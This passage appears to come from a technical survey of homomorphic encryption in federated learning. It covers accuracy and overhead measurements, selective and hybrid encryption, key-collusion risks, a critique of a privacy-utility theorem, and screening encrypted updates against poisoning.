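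The limits in the table come from estimates of how much computation known attacks need. Regev's theorem does not directly support them, because his survey states it for errors with a standard deviation of at least $2\sqrt{n}$, about 90 for $n = 2{,}048$, while the table assumes 3.19. Bossuat and colleagues calculated the limits with the Lattice Estimator, an open-source program that covers the main attacks on LWE but leaves out some combined ones. The tables do not cover sparse keys, in which most coefficients are zero. The estimates also treat Ring-LWE as plain LWE, because in 2024 nobody knew how to exploit its structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) has since described a quantum attack on some versions of Ring-LWE, but no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers. Bossuat and colleagues expect that advances in code-breaking may change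 the figures, and they publish their scripts so that others can recalculate them.

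## The view that clients should hold the key and lose no accuracy

In a shared-key system, every client holds the same decryption key and the server does not. People who build such systems say the server learns nothing from the updates and the model is as accurate as one trained without encryption. Zhang and colleagues consider it a drawback that the server can no longer read the model, but on this view the model that matters is the one the clients decrypt.

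### An early shared-key system

Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption*, started from an earlier method in which clients sent gradients to a server unencrypted. They pointed out that an honest-but-curious server could extract information about the clients' data from those gradients, and they proposed the following procedure instead:

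1. The clients set up a public key and a decryption key. All of them hold the decryption key, and the server does not.
2. One client chooses the starting weights $W$, encrypts them and uploads them.
3. A client downloads the encrypted weights, decrypts them and computes the gradient $G$ on a small batch of its own data.
4. The client multiplies the gradient by the negative step size, $-\eta$, then encrypts the result and uploads it.
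5. The server adds the two ciphertexts, which gives an encryption of $W - \eta G$. The next client downloads this, and the process repeats from step 3.

Unlike federated averaging, this procedure has no rounds, so clients don't have to wait for one another. The server only does addition in both procedures.

Phong and colleagues built two versions. One used Paillier, an older additively homomorphic scheme that is secure only if factoring large numbers is hard, so a large quantum computer could break it. The other used plain LWE. Its ciphertext is more compact than Regev's because a single random part of $n$ numbers serves a whole list of $\ell$ weights, so it contains $n + \ell$ numbers instead of $\ell(n+1)$.

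Phong and colleagues claimed that their system leaks no information to the server and preserves accuracy. The privacy claim follows from IND-CPA security, since the server sees only the public key and ciphertexts. The accuracy claim follows because the decrypted sum equals the ordinary sum up to rounding.

### Accuracy in practice

How much accuracy a real system loses depends on how precisely it represents the weights. Saengtong, Sinthong and Rattanavipanon (2026) measured this for CKKS in *Exploring CKKS Parameter Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Learning*. In their system, each client gets a model tailored to its own data but shares some or all of the model's weights during training. Three clients trained models with 30,200 to 8 million weights to recognise handwriting, detect smiles in photographs and judge the sentiment of tweets.

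The researchers varied the scale $\Delta$, by which CKKS multiplies each weight before adding noise. With a scale of about $2^{26}$ or more, the models were as accurate as those trained without encryption. At $2^{22}$, accuracy often fell by more than one percentage point, and in the two larger models it began to decline partway through training, after 25 rounds for the handwriting model and 10 for the tweet model. At $2^{18}$, the models were useless.

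The noise bound from the previous section helps explain these thresholds. The system uses $n = 8{,}192$, for which the noise in a new ciphertext is at most about 315,000. That is more than $2^{18}$, so the noise can be as large as a weight of 1, but it is only about 0.5% of $2^{26}$. (The system packs its weights differently from the version behind that bound, so this is only a rough guide.)

Jin, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *FedML-HE*, also found no change in the accuracy of a 1.7-million-weight model at scales of $2^{33}$ and above. In *A Privacy-Centric Approach* (2025), the averaged model classified 65.92% of test samples correctly both with and without encryption, and the results were also identical on three subsets of the test data.

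These comparisons assume that the server would only have averaged the updates, but a server that can read them can do more. For example, if clients have very different data, it can sort them into groups and train a separate model for each group. Ben Ali, Péninou and colleagues (2026), in *Encryption-Compatible Clustered Federated Learning via Distributed Expectation-Maximization over Metadata*, note that this sorting is prohibitively slow on ciphertexts. They instead have each client work out which group it belongs to, so that the server again only does addition.

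A server that can't read updates also has trouble spotting harmful ones. Gül, Tunuguntla and colleagues (2026), in *SecureDrive-FL*, trained a model to recognise ten kinds of driver behaviour while two of the six clients sent malicious updates. Accuracy fell to 10–14%, close to random guessing, both without protection and when the only protection was encrypting selected weights. It stayed at about 74% when clients limited the size of their gradients and added random noise to them.

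### How much larger and slower

In 2023, Jin and colleagues measured how encrypting whole models with CKKS affected their size and processing time with three clients. ResNet-50, an image model with 26 million weights, grew from 98 megabytes to 1.58 gigabytes, and processing a round took 47 seconds instead of 5. The language model BERT, with 109 million weights, grew from 418 megabytes to 6.8 gigabytes. Llama 2, with 6.7 billion weights, grew from 13.5 to 417 gigabytes, and processing a round took 3.6 hours instead of 40 minutes.

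Most models became about 17 times larger when encrypted. Llama 2 grew 31-fold because its unencrypted weights take up two bytes each instead of four. Very small models grow the most, because a ciphertext is the same size even when it is nearly empty. A linear model with 101 weights grew from 1.1 to 266 kilobytes.

The effect on training depends on network bandwidth. At 15.6 megabytes per second, which Jin and colleagues used for a link between the western United States and northern Europe, sending the encrypted ResNet-50 takes about 100 seconds, compared with 6 for the unencrypted model. At 592 megabytes per second, which they used for a link within one region, sending the encrypted model takes less than 3 seconds.

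The 2026 system of Saengtong and colleagues is more compact. A client training the 6.6-million-weight handwriting model sends and receives a total of 257 to 468 megabytes per round, depending on the parameters. That is about five to nine times the traffic without encryption, which would be about 53 megabytes.

Their timings on a desktop computer, with fairly large parameters, show when encryption slows a client down:

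| Task | Weights | Training | Encryption | Decryption | Encryption and decryption as share of round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles | 30,200 | 2.04 s | 0.03 s | 0.01 s | 1.6% |
| Handwriting | 6.6 million | 1.26 s | 6.65 s | 0.90 s | 82% |
| Tweets | 8 million | 1.05 s | 8.21 s | 1.12 s | 84% |

Encryption took up most of the round for the larger models partly because each client had only a hundredth of the dataset and finished training in about a second. Encryption time doesn't depend on training time, so an extra eight seconds would make little difference to a hospital that trains for an hour.

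Both systems still use far more than the 86 bits per weight, or 2.7 times the unencrypted size, in the previous section's hospital example. One reason is that they use general CKKS, which fits only $n/2$ weights into a ciphertext. Another is that the server multiplies each client's ciphertext by a fraction reflecting the size of its dataset, which requires a larger $q$. Clients can instead do this multiplication before encrypting. Jin and colleagues report that NVIDIA's federated learning software saves time this way, but each client then has to know its share of the total data.

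Clients can also shrink the encrypted upload by sending fewer weights. LoRA, for example, leaves the original model fixed and trains a small set of additional weights. Jin and colleagues used it to cut the encrypted upload for BERT from 6.8 gigabytes to 17 megabytes. Every weight that leaves the client is still encrypted, so semantic security covers the whole upload.

### Encrypting only the most sensitive weights

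Jin and colleagues' main proposal was to encrypt only part of the update. Each client first estimates how strongly each weight's gradient depends on the client's training data. The clients encrypt these estimates and combine them through the server, then agree on a list of the most sensitive weights, called a mask. In every later round, they encrypt the weights on the list and send the rest unencrypted.

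For an image model with 86 million weights, encrypting 10% of the weights instead of all of them reduced the data from 5.35 gigabytes to 844 megabytes and the processing time from 113 to 31 seconds. Encrypting nothing would have taken 330 megabytes and 18 seconds. In tests on a small image model, encrypting the most sensitive 10% of weights was enough to stop a gradient inversion attack, but when weights were chosen at random, 42.5% had to be encrypted. On BERT, encrypting the most sensitive 30% gave better protection than encrypting a random 75%.

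A partly encrypted update fails the IND-CPA test because an attacker can choose two updates that differ in an unencrypted weight, read that weight and tell the updates apart every time. Semantic security still covers the encrypted part, but this means only that the ciphertext adds nothing to what the unencrypted weights already reveal.

They can reveal a great deal, because the weights in an update come from the same data. Consider a layer with two inputs and two outputs. If a client computes the gradient from a single example, each entry is the product of an input and an error. With inputs 3 and 5 and errors 2 and 1, the gradient is

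$$\begin{pmatrix} 6 & 10 \\ 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the client encrypts only the largest entry, 10. The columns are multiples of each other, so the server can calculate the hidden entry as 6 × 5 / 3 = 10 without decrypting it. The server also learns from the second row alone that the inputs are in the ratio 3 to 5. Averaging over many examples removes this exact pattern but not every relationship between the weights.

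Jin and colleagues defend their method with differential privacy, which measures leakage by a number $\varepsilon$. Changing one person's data can change the probability of any output by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon = 0$ means nothing leaks. They assign $\varepsilon = 0$ to the encrypted weights and add up the leakage from the unencrypted ones. If the sensitivities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, encrypting the most sensitive fraction $p$ of the weights leaves $(1-p)^2$ of the original total leakage.

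By this formula, encrypting 10% of the weights still leaves 81% of the leakage, and encrypting 30% leaves 49%. The formula assumes that clients add random noise to the unencrypted weights. Without that noise, $\varepsilon$ has no finite limit and the guarantee disappears, but adding it means the method no longer matches the accuracy of ordinary training. *Advancing Practical Homomorphic Encryption for Federated Learning* (2025) derives a limit on how well an attacker can reconstruct data from a partly encrypted update, but that analysis also adds noise to the unencrypted gradients.

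The practical case therefore depends on how the method holds up against known attacks. Gu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Selective Encryption Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, who include several of the researchers behind FedML-HE, tested it against three attacks. They compared the original sensitivity score with a simpler rule, which encrypts the largest entries of the gradient. The table gives the smallest share of the gradient that clients had to encrypt to reach a chosen level of protection:

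| Attack | Model | Sensitivity score | Largest entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverting Gradients | Two image models | 30% | 20% |
| LAMP | BERT | Not reached | 40% |
| LAMP | GPT-2, first dataset | Not reached | 10% |
| LAMP | GPT-2, second dataset | 60% | 10% |
| DAGER | GPT-2, both datasets | 0.2–0.5% | 1% |

On BERT, the sensitivity score failed even with 60% of the gradient encrypted. Even an approximate version took almost an hour to calculate for BERT, whereas clients already have the size of each gradient entry. Choosing layers by intuition also worked poorly. Encrypting all of GPT-2's attention layers, which hold 23% of its weights, still let LAMP recover most of the words in the training sentences.

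Gu and colleagues made the test hard for the defence by giving the attacker the correct labels and computing each gradient from a single example. But they used only ten images and five to ten sentences per dataset, and the results varied widely between examples. They concluded that no selection rule is best against every attack. Clients can't know what share they must encrypt to resist future attacks, and a server can store their updates and attack them later.

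The mask can also leak information. In the driver-monitoring system of Gül and colleagues, each client chooses its own mask, encrypts the entries above a threshold and sends their positions unencrypted. In the simple word-count model that McMahan and colleagues described, positions alone can show which words a person has typed. Jin and colleagues avoid this by using one mask for all clients.

Gül and colleagues do add noise to the gradients, and selective encryption increases the running time by only 8–10%. However, they put the total leakage over 120 rounds at $\varepsilon \approx 49$. A leakage that high allows one record to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of more than $10^{21}$, so the formal guarantee is very weak.

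### Hybrid encryption

Hybrid encryption keeps the whole update encrypted and moves most of the work to the server. It uses a symmetric cipher, which encrypts and decrypts with the same key. Such ciphers are fast, barely increase the size of the data, and have short keys. *Optimization Methods and Software for Federated Learning* (2025) compares a 16-byte key for the standard cipher AES-128 with about 420,000 bytes for CKKS keys.

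Correia and colleagues combined BFV with PASTA, a symmetric cipher designed for this purpose. PASTA turns a short key $k$ into a long list of random-looking numbers, the keystream $Z(k)$. The client adds the keystream to its weights $w$ and sends

$$c = w + Z(k) \bmod 65{,}537$$

together with a BFV encryption of $k$. The server can't read $k$, but it can carry out PASTA's calculations on the encrypted key, which gives an encryption of $Z(k)$. Subtracting this from $c$ leaves a BFV encryption of $w$, which the server can add to those of other clients as usual.

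In a test with 12 clients and a model of about 8,000 weights, encryption took 0.33 seconds, compared with 3.18 seconds with BFV alone. Uploads were more than 2,000 times smaller than in the BFV system that Correia and colleagues built for comparison. Clients still had to download the average as BFV ciphertexts, so total traffic only halved.

The 2,000-fold saving is due more to the inefficiency of that BFV system than to hybrid encryption. With the hospitals' parameters from the previous section, 8,000 weights would fit into four BFV ciphertexts totalling 88 kilobytes. The encrypted PASTA key alone is about 1.8 megabytes. A client could send this key once and reuse it with a fresh keystream each round, so the hybrid method is more useful for large models.

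However, the server is slow at processing large models. Converting one client's 8,000 weights took 1,451 seconds, so a round with four clients took 1.6 hours. Adding the ciphertexts in the BFV system took less than a tenth of a second. Conversion time grows in proportion to the number of weights, so a million-weight model would take about 50 hours per client. Correia and colleagues ran the test on a slow cloud processor and suggest processing clients and blocks of weights in parallel, but the gap with BFV is very large.

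The conversion also requires multiplying ciphertexts, which federated averaging otherwise avoids. It therefore needs a larger $q$ and the extra public key that Fan and Vercauteren had to assume was safe to publish. Semantic security covers the entire update if PASTA is also secure and clients never reuse a keystream.

Accuracy fell in this system, from 99.0% without encryption to 98.2% with BFV and 97.4% with the hybrid method. Coarse rounding is a likely reason for the hybrid result. The server multiplies each client's weights by its number of training batches, and the sum across clients must stay below 65,537. With four clients training on 63 batches each, that leaves 8 bits per weight. Since the weights can range from −5 to 5, the rounded values are about 0.04 apart, a spacing thousands of times coarser than in the hospital example.

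Part of the difference is probably due to chance. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning using Hybrid Homomorphic Encryption* reports accuracies between 97.3% and 98.4% for three variants that differ only in how they protect the PASTA key. *A Privacy-Centric Approach* uses a different cipher and converts to CKKS, and its hybrid method matched unencrypted averaging exactly.

### One client with the key can expose the rest

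The privacy claim for all shared-key systems depends on the assumption that no client gives the server the key, or anything decrypted with it beyond what the protocol allows. Saengtong and colleagues explicitly assume that clients are honest and don't collude with the server, reasoning that banks and hospitals are subject to privacy regulations and have little incentive to misbehave. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who controls both the server and one client can decrypt every other client's model, and their security proof covers only attackers who control one or the other.

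The attack requires no skill, because the server has every client's ciphertext and the shared key decrypts each one as easily as it decrypts the sum. The colluding client doesn't have to reveal the key. The server can send it another client's ciphertext, and the colluding client can send back the plaintext.

If the key leaks, a server that has stored the ciphertexts can also decrypt every past update that clients encrypted under that key. Changing keys regularly limits the damage to the rounds that used the leaked key.

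The risk grows with the number of clients. If each client has an independent 1% chance of leaking the key, through dishonesty or a break-in, the chance that at least one does is 11% with 12 clients and 63% with 100. *SelectiveShield* (2025) treats malicious insiders as a reason to look for designs in which clients never receive the decryption key.

A client can also misuse the key without the server's help. In Correia and colleagues' system, one client, Eve, might intercept what another client, Alice, sends to the server. Eve can decrypt Alice's PASTA key with the BFV key they share, then use the PASTA key to decrypt Alice's weights.

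*Towards Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning using Hybrid Homomorphic Encryption* proposes two ways to stop this. In the first, called masking, a trusted authority gives each client a random number $M$ and also sends it to the server. Alice encrypts $k + M$ instead of $k$. If Eve decrypts this, she gets only the sum and can't learn anything about $k$ without $M$. The server subtracts $M$ from the ciphertext and continues as before. Masking adds about 0.02 seconds per client and doesn't change the upload size.

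The other method uses RSA, a common public-key scheme. Alice encrypts her PASTA key with BFV and then encrypts the result with the server's RSA key, so that only the server can remove the outer layer. A BFV ciphertext is much too long for a single RSA encryption, so with 3,072-bit keys Alice has to split it into 5,743 pieces. The RSA layer adds less than half a second for the client and makes the upload 31% larger, and the server needs about 12 seconds to remove it.

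Both methods protect against eavesdropping, which an ordinary encrypted connection between each client and the server would also prevent. Saengtong and colleagues assume that clients use one. Neither method helps if Eve works with the server, because the server can remove the mask or the RSA layer, leaving Alice's PASTA key encrypted only under the BFV key that Eve holds. The 2026 system still relies on a trusted authority and on the assumption that no client colludes with the server. Removing that assumption requires splitting the key so that no client can decrypt alone.

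## The view that privacy from the server must cost utility

Zhang and colleagues argue that clients can't hide their updates from the server without losing some utility. Their no-free-lunch theorem sets a minimum for a weighted sum of privacy leakage and utility loss, so the two can't both be close to zero. For homomorphic encryption, they conclude that a server without the key learns nothing but has a useless model, while a server with the key has a good model but learns as much as it would from unencrypted updates.

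### Measuring leakage and utility loss

The attacker is a semi-honest server that already has some idea of what a client's private data might be. Its beliefs assign a probability to each possible value $d$ of those data. The theorem compares the server's beliefs in three situations:

- $F^B$: before it sees anything
- $F^A$: after it sees what the client actually sent
- $F^O$: after it sees the client's original weights, without protection

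The privacy leakage for one client is the distance between $F^A$ and $F^B$:

$$\epsilon_p = \sqrt{\mathrm{JS}(F^A \,\|\, F^B)}$$

Here JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with their average $M = (P+Q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P \,\|\, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_d P(d) \ln\frac{P(d)}{M(d)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_d Q(d) \ln\frac{Q(d)}{M(d)}$$

The divergence ranges from zero, when the distributions are identical, to at most $\ln 2$, so $\epsilon_p$ lies between 0 and about 0.83. With several clients, $\epsilon_p$ is the average over all of them.

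Suppose the private fact is a single bit, such as whether a certain person is in a hospital's records. The server starts at 50/50. After seeing the original weights, it is 90% sure that the person is there. The average of the two distributions is 70/30, and the divergence is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.9\ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.7} + 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.3}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.7} + 0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.3}\right) \approx 0.102$$

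Its square root, about 0.32, is the leakage. If the weights had made the server certain, the leakage would have been 0.46.

Utility loss is the drop in the averaged model's expected performance, for example its accuracy:

$$\epsilon_u = U(P_a^O) - U(P_a^S)$$

$P_a^O$ is the distribution of the averaged model without protection, and $P_a^S$ is its distribution with protection. The model has a distribution because training is partly random, for instance in the order of the batches.

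### The inequality and its constants

The theorem states that

$$C_1 \le \epsilon_p + C_2\,\epsilon_u$$

$C_1$ is the leakage without any protection, which is the average over clients of $\sqrt{\mathrm{JS}(F^O \,\|\, F^B)}$. In the one-bit example it is 0.32. $C_2$ sets the exchange rate between privacy and utility:

$$C_2 = \frac{\gamma}{4\Delta}\left(e^{2\xi} - 1\right)$$

The constant $\xi$ measures how revealing the weights can be. If $f(d)$ is the server's belief in data $d$ before seeing weights $w$, and $f(d \mid w)$ is its belief afterwards, then $\xi$ is the largest value of $|\ln (f(d \mid w)/f(d))|$ over all weights and data. In the one-bit example, the belief that the person is absent falls from 0.5 to 0.1, a factor of 5. If no other weights would be more revealing, $\xi = \ln 5 \approx 1.61$ and $e^{2\xi} = 25$.

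The other two constants depend on how much the protection changes what the server receives. Zhang and colleagues measure this change by the total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The constant $\gamma$ is the change in the individual updates divided by the change in their average. The constant $\Delta$ is a gap in utility, and the proof shows where it comes from. It is unrelated to the encryption scale written with the same letter.

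### The proof

The square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence obeys the triangle inequality, which means that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Going from $F^O$ to $F^B$ by way of $F^A$ gives

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{JS}(F^O \,\|\, F^B)} \le \sqrt{\mathrm{JS}(F^A \,\|\, F^B)} + \sqrt{\mathrm{JS}(F^A \,\|\, F^O)}$$

Averaging over clients turns the left side into $C_1$ and the first term on the right into $\epsilon_p$. The remaining step is to bound the last term, the distance between the server's beliefs with and without protection.

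Both sets of beliefs are averages of $f(d \mid w)$ over the weights that the server might see:

$$F^A(d) = \sum_w f(d \mid w)\,P^S(w), \qquad F^O(d) = \sum_w f(d \mid w)\,P^O(w)$$

where $P^O$ and $P^S$ are the distributions of one client's original and protected weights. Protection shifts a share TV of the probability from some weights to others. By the definition of $\xi$, the value of $f(d \mid w)$ for one set of weights is at most $e^{2\xi}$ times its value for another. If $f_{\min}(d)$ is the smallest of these values, then

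$$|F^A(d) - F^O(d)| \le (e^{2\xi} - 1)\,\mathrm{TV}\,f_{\min}(d)$$

Now let $M$ be the average of $F^A$ and $F^O$. The product of two numbers is at most the square of their average, so $F^A/M \le M/F^O$. Substituting this into the definition of the divergence gives

$$\mathrm{JS}(F^A \,\|\, F^O) \le \frac{1}{2}\sum_d |F^A(d) - F^O(d)| \left|\ln\frac{M(d)}{F^O(d)}\right|$$

For positive numbers, $|\ln(a/b)|$ is at most $|a-b|$ divided by the smaller of the two. Since $M$ lies halfway between $F^A$ and $F^O$, the logarithm is at most $\frac{1}{2}(e^{2\xi}-1)\,\mathrm{TV}$. The values of $f_{\min}(d)$ add up to at most 1, so the whole divergence is at most $\frac{1}{4}(e^{2\xi}-1)^2\,\mathrm{TV}^2$. Taking the square root and averaging over clients gives what may be called the distortion bound:

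$$C_1 \le \epsilon_p + \frac{1}{2}(e^{2\xi}-1)\,\overline{\mathrm{TV}}$$

where $\overline{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the average change in the clients' updates.

The last part connects this change to utility. Zhang and colleagues assume that training has converged, so that every unprotected averaged model has the best possible utility. Their Assumption 4.1 adds that there is a positive gap $\Delta$ such that the protected model comes within $\Delta$ of the best utility with a probability of at most $\mathrm{TV}_a/2$. $\mathrm{TV}_a$ is the change in the averaged model. In all other cases, the protected model loses more than $\Delta$, so

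$$\epsilon_u \ge \Delta\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TV}_a}{2}\right) \ge \frac{\Delta}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}_a$$

Zhang and colleagues reach the right-hand bound by a longer route. It implies that $\mathrm{TV}_a$ is at most $2\epsilon_u/\Delta$, and since $\overline{\mathrm{TV}} = \gamma\,\mathrm{TV}_a$, the distortion bound becomes

$$C_1 \le \epsilon_p + \frac{\gamma}{\Delta}(e^{2\xi}-1)\,\epsilon_u$$

This has the promised form, but the constant is four times the printed $C_2$.

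### What the theorem implies for encryption

In Theorem 4.6, Zhang and colleagues apply this result to the approximate eigenvector scheme of Gentry, Sahai and Waters. The argument doesn't depend on the details of that scheme and works equally well for BFV.

If the server doesn't have the key, it sees only ciphertexts. The proof treats semantic security as meaning that a ciphertext leaves the server's beliefs completely unchanged, so $f(d \mid w) = f(d)$ for every ciphertext $w$. Then $F^A = F^B$ and $\epsilon_p = 0$, and the inequality gives

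$$\epsilon_u \ge \frac{C_1}{C_2}$$

If the server has the key, it can decrypt the averaged model perfectly, so $\epsilon_u = 0$. Zhang and colleagues then use the same inequality to conclude that $\epsilon_p \ge C_1$.

That second conclusion is right, but the inequality can't prove it. When the server decrypts, it gets back the original weights, so nothing has changed and $\gamma$ is 0/0. Assumption 4.1 fails as well, because it would require the model to be near-optimal with probability zero when it is in fact always optimal. The distortion bound still works, since setting $\overline{\mathrm{TV}} = 0$ gives $\epsilon_p \ge C_1$ directly. One can even replace the inequality with an equation. A server that decrypts the original weights has the same beliefs as one that received them unencrypted, so $F^A = F^O$ and

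$$\epsilon_p = C_1$$

In the one-bit example, the leakage is 0 without the key and 0.32 with it.

The theorem's lower bound on utility loss is much smaller than the actual loss. Suppose the averaged model classifies 90% of test samples correctly, and a ciphertext misread as a list of weights gets 10% right. Then $\Delta$ is just under 0.8. Encryption changes both the updates and their average almost completely, so $\gamma$ is about 1. With the corrected constant, $C_2 = 24/0.8 = 30$, and the theorem guarantees a utility loss of $0.32/30$, or about one percentage point, while the actual loss is 80 points.

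The bound also gets weaker as the weights become more revealing. If some possible weights would let the server rule out one value of the bit, $f(d \mid w)$ is zero, $\xi$ is infinite, and $C_1/C_2$ is zero because $C_1$ never exceeds 0.83. Gradient inversion attacks that recover photographs almost perfectly come close to this case.

A server that misreads ciphertexts as weights obviously has a bad model, even without the theorem. Whether this reflects a general law matters more, and that depends on the definitions.

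### Checking the definitions

One problem is that the theorem is trivial under one possible reading of $P^O$, the distribution over which it averages the server's beliefs. If $P^O$ is the overall probability of each set of weights, across all the data that the client might have had, then the average belief always equals the prior, so $F^O = F^B$ and $C_1 = 0$. For example, if half of the possible updates raise the server's belief from 50% to 90% and the other half lower it to 10%, the average is still 50%.

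$P^O$ must therefore be the distribution of the weights given the client's actual data, so its only randomness comes from training. This fits the setup of Zhang and colleagues, in which each client learns its weights from its own data set. The 0.32 in the one-bit example is also based on this reading, with the assumption that the hospital's full records determine the weights and that these particular weights lead to a belief of 90%.

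The definition of $\gamma$ is also inconsistent. The theorem divides the sum of the changes in the clients' updates by the change in the average, while the proof uses the mean of those changes instead of the sum. With $K$ clients, the theorem's $\gamma$ is therefore $K$ times larger. For four or more clients, this happens to make up for the missing factor of four in $C_2$, so the printed theorem is true but looser than necessary. For two or three clients, the proof doesn't support the printed theorem.

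For Gaussian noise, Zhang and colleagues could only place $\gamma$ between 1/150 and 150, but it is exactly 1 if one uses the mean. In their example, all clients have the same distribution, so averaging shrinks the spread of the protected and unprotected weights by the same factor. Rescaling two distributions by the same factor doesn't change the total variation distance between them.

Assumption 4.1 can hold only if $\mathrm{TV}_a$, the distance between the distributions of the protected and unprotected models, is at least 2/3. The two distributions overlap by $1 - \mathrm{TV}_a$. In the overlap, the protected model is the same as some unprotected model, and the proof takes all of those to be optimal. The protected model is therefore near-optimal with a probability of at least $1 - \mathrm{TV}_a$, while the assumption allows at most $\mathrm{TV}_a/2$. The inequality between leakage and utility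 thus covers only protections that change the averaged model drastically, such as encryption as seen by a server without the key. It does not cover light noise.

A milder assumption would repair much of this. The proof only needs at most half of the probability that the protection moves to land on near-optimal models. Even then, a minimum for a weighted sum is not the same as a trade-off. Zhang and colleagues write that a decrease in leakage requires some increase in utility loss, but this follows only when the sum is already at its minimum. In the one-bit example, the distortion bound reads

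$$\epsilon_p \ge 0.32 - 12\,\overline{\mathrm{TV}}$$

If a protection changes the distribution of updates by more than about 2.7%, the right side of the bound is negative, so the bound allows zero leakage. $C_2$ also depends on the protection, through $\Delta$ and $\gamma$, so different protections don't lie on a common curve.

A trade-off between privacy and utility is more plausible for noise than for encryption, which anyone with the key can undo completely. If clients add random numbers to their weights, everyone gets a noisier model, and stronger noise hides more but does more damage. The same is true to some extent if clients leave out part of the update.

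### Whose utility counts

Theorem 4.6 depends on measuring utility at the server. Zhang and colleagues remark that the global model remains encrypted, so the utility "evaluated by server" is far from optimal. Clients with the key can decrypt and use the same model, and in the experiments described earlier it was usually about as accurate as a model trained without encryption.

The paper's definitions suggest that utility means the model's usefulness to the clients. Utility loss is an average over clients, each of which has its own utility function. In the training procedure, the clients download the averaged model and continue training from it, so they must be able to decrypt it.

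The treatment of secret sharing supports the same conclusion. Each client splits its update into random-looking pieces that reveal the update only when combined, so the server or servers receive distorted information about each client, as they do with encryption. Zhang and colleagues still put the utility loss of secret sharing at zero because the average is unchanged, and they note that there is no continuous trade-off in this case. With homomorphic encryption and client-held keys, the average that clients decrypt is also unchanged, so the utility loss is zero by the same standard.

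Later in 2022, Zhang, Kang and colleagues adopted this standard in *Trading Off Privacy, Utility and Efficiency in Federated Learning*. They assumed that each client has a decryption key when they measured utility, and found that the Paillier scheme has a utility loss of exactly zero. Four of the five people who wrote the first paper also worked on the second.

The table shows how much depends on this choice, ignoring rounding errors:

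| | Only the clients have the key | The server also has the key |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage to the server | 0 | $C_1$ |
| Utility loss at the server | At least $C_1/C_2$ | 0 |
| Utility loss at the clients | 0 | 0 |

Zero leakage to the server and zero utility loss at the clients are mathematically compatible. The inequality between leakage and utility doesn't apply when the clients' averaged model is unchanged, because Assumption 4.1 then fails. The distortion bound still applies, but in the one-bit example it requires only that 0.32 be no more than 12.

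The best defence of measuring utility at the server is that, in many systems, the server belongs to the organisation that pays for training and wants the result. A company that trains a keyboard model on its users' phones needs to test the model and put it into its products. If it can't read the model, the training has failed for the company, however well the model works on the phones that took part. By contrast, when a group of hospitals hires a cloud provider to add up its ciphertexts, the provider has no use for the model.

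Clients can make up for some of this. They can test the decrypted model on their own data and report its accuracy, but the server has to trust their reports. They can also send the decrypted average back, which gives the server the full utility of the model but also information that the theorem's no-key case leaves out.

The server's difficulty in spotting harmful updates can also reduce utility, even by the clients' standard, because a sabotaged model is worse for them too. The theorem doesn't cover this loss, since it assumes that everyone follows the protocol.

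### Screening encrypted updates for poisoning

In a poisoning attack, a malicious client trains on doctored data or sends a doctored update to damage the shared model. A server that can read updates can defend against this in several ways. One is Krum, which picks the update closest to its neighbours. With $n$ clients, of which at most $f$ are malicious, the server calculates the squared distance between each pair of updates. Each update's score is the sum of its $n - f - 2$ smallest distances, and the update with the lowest score becomes the new model.

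Suppose five clients send the values 0.48, 0.50, 0.51, 0.54 and 5.00 for a single weight, and at most one client is malicious. The ordinary average is 1.41, far from anything the honest clients sent. Krum scores each value by adding its two smallest squared distances to the other values, then chooses the value with the lowest score. Here it chooses 0.50, which scores $0.01^2 + 0.02^2 = 0.0005$, while 5.00 scores about 40.

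The trimmed mean rule sorts the clients' values for each weight and drops the highest and lowest before averaging. FLTrust requires the server to have a small trusted data set, which the server uses to compute a reference update. The server then gives more influence to clients whose updates point in a similar direction to the reference, and none to those whose updates point the opposite way.

A server can calculate squared distances on ciphertexts by subtracting, multiplying and adding, though the multiplication brings back overhead that plain averaging avoids. Finding the smallest distance is harder. *ByzSFL* (2025), which describes a system for screening encrypted gradients against a reference update, notes that standard CKKS doesn't support range comparisons. Practical systems therefore tend to decrypt some intermediate result and compare the decrypted values.

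Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Lancelot*, give the decryption key to a trusted key centre, separate from both the clients and the server:

1. The clients encrypt their models with CKKS and send them to the server.
2. The server computes the encrypted distances between the models and sends them to the key centre.
3. The key centre decrypts and sorts the distances. It encodes its choice of clients as a mask and returns this to the server.
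4. The server uses the mask to combine the chosen models without learning which ones they are.
5. The key centre decrypts the result and sends it to all clients.

Jiang and colleagues tested three screening rules against simulated attacks, and all three gave better models than plain averaging. The table compares computation times per epoch for an image model with 21 million weights. OpenFHE is a widely used open-source encryption library, while Lancelot runs on graphics processors and uses several other shortcuts.

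| Rule | Clients | Unencrypted | Lancelot | OpenFHE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10 | 30 seconds | 9 minutes | 3.2 hours |
| Multi-Krum | 50 | 41 seconds | 3.9 hours | 3.9 days |
| Median | 100 | 81 seconds | 12.4 hours | 11 days |

Much of the increase comes from the number of pairs, which grows from 45 with ten clients to 4,950 with 100. For a small model with about 62,000 weights and ten clients, Lancelot needs less than four seconds, so screening is practical for a few institutions with small models. It is too slow for large groups with large models, at least on the hardware that Jiang and colleagues used.

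Jiang and colleagues describe their sorting method as having zero information leakage, but the key centre learns the distance between every two clients' models. These distances could reveal, for instance, which hospitals have similar patients. If the key centre and the server colluded, they could decrypt every update.

Krum also exposes one client's full update, whether or not the updates are encrypted. It outputs a single client's update, which everyone receives when the key centre decrypts and distributes the result. The recipients don't know whose it is, but they can run a gradient inversion attack on it. Multi-Krum avoids this by combining several updates. Lancelot's version of Median picks clients by distance, so it has the same weakness if it picks only one.

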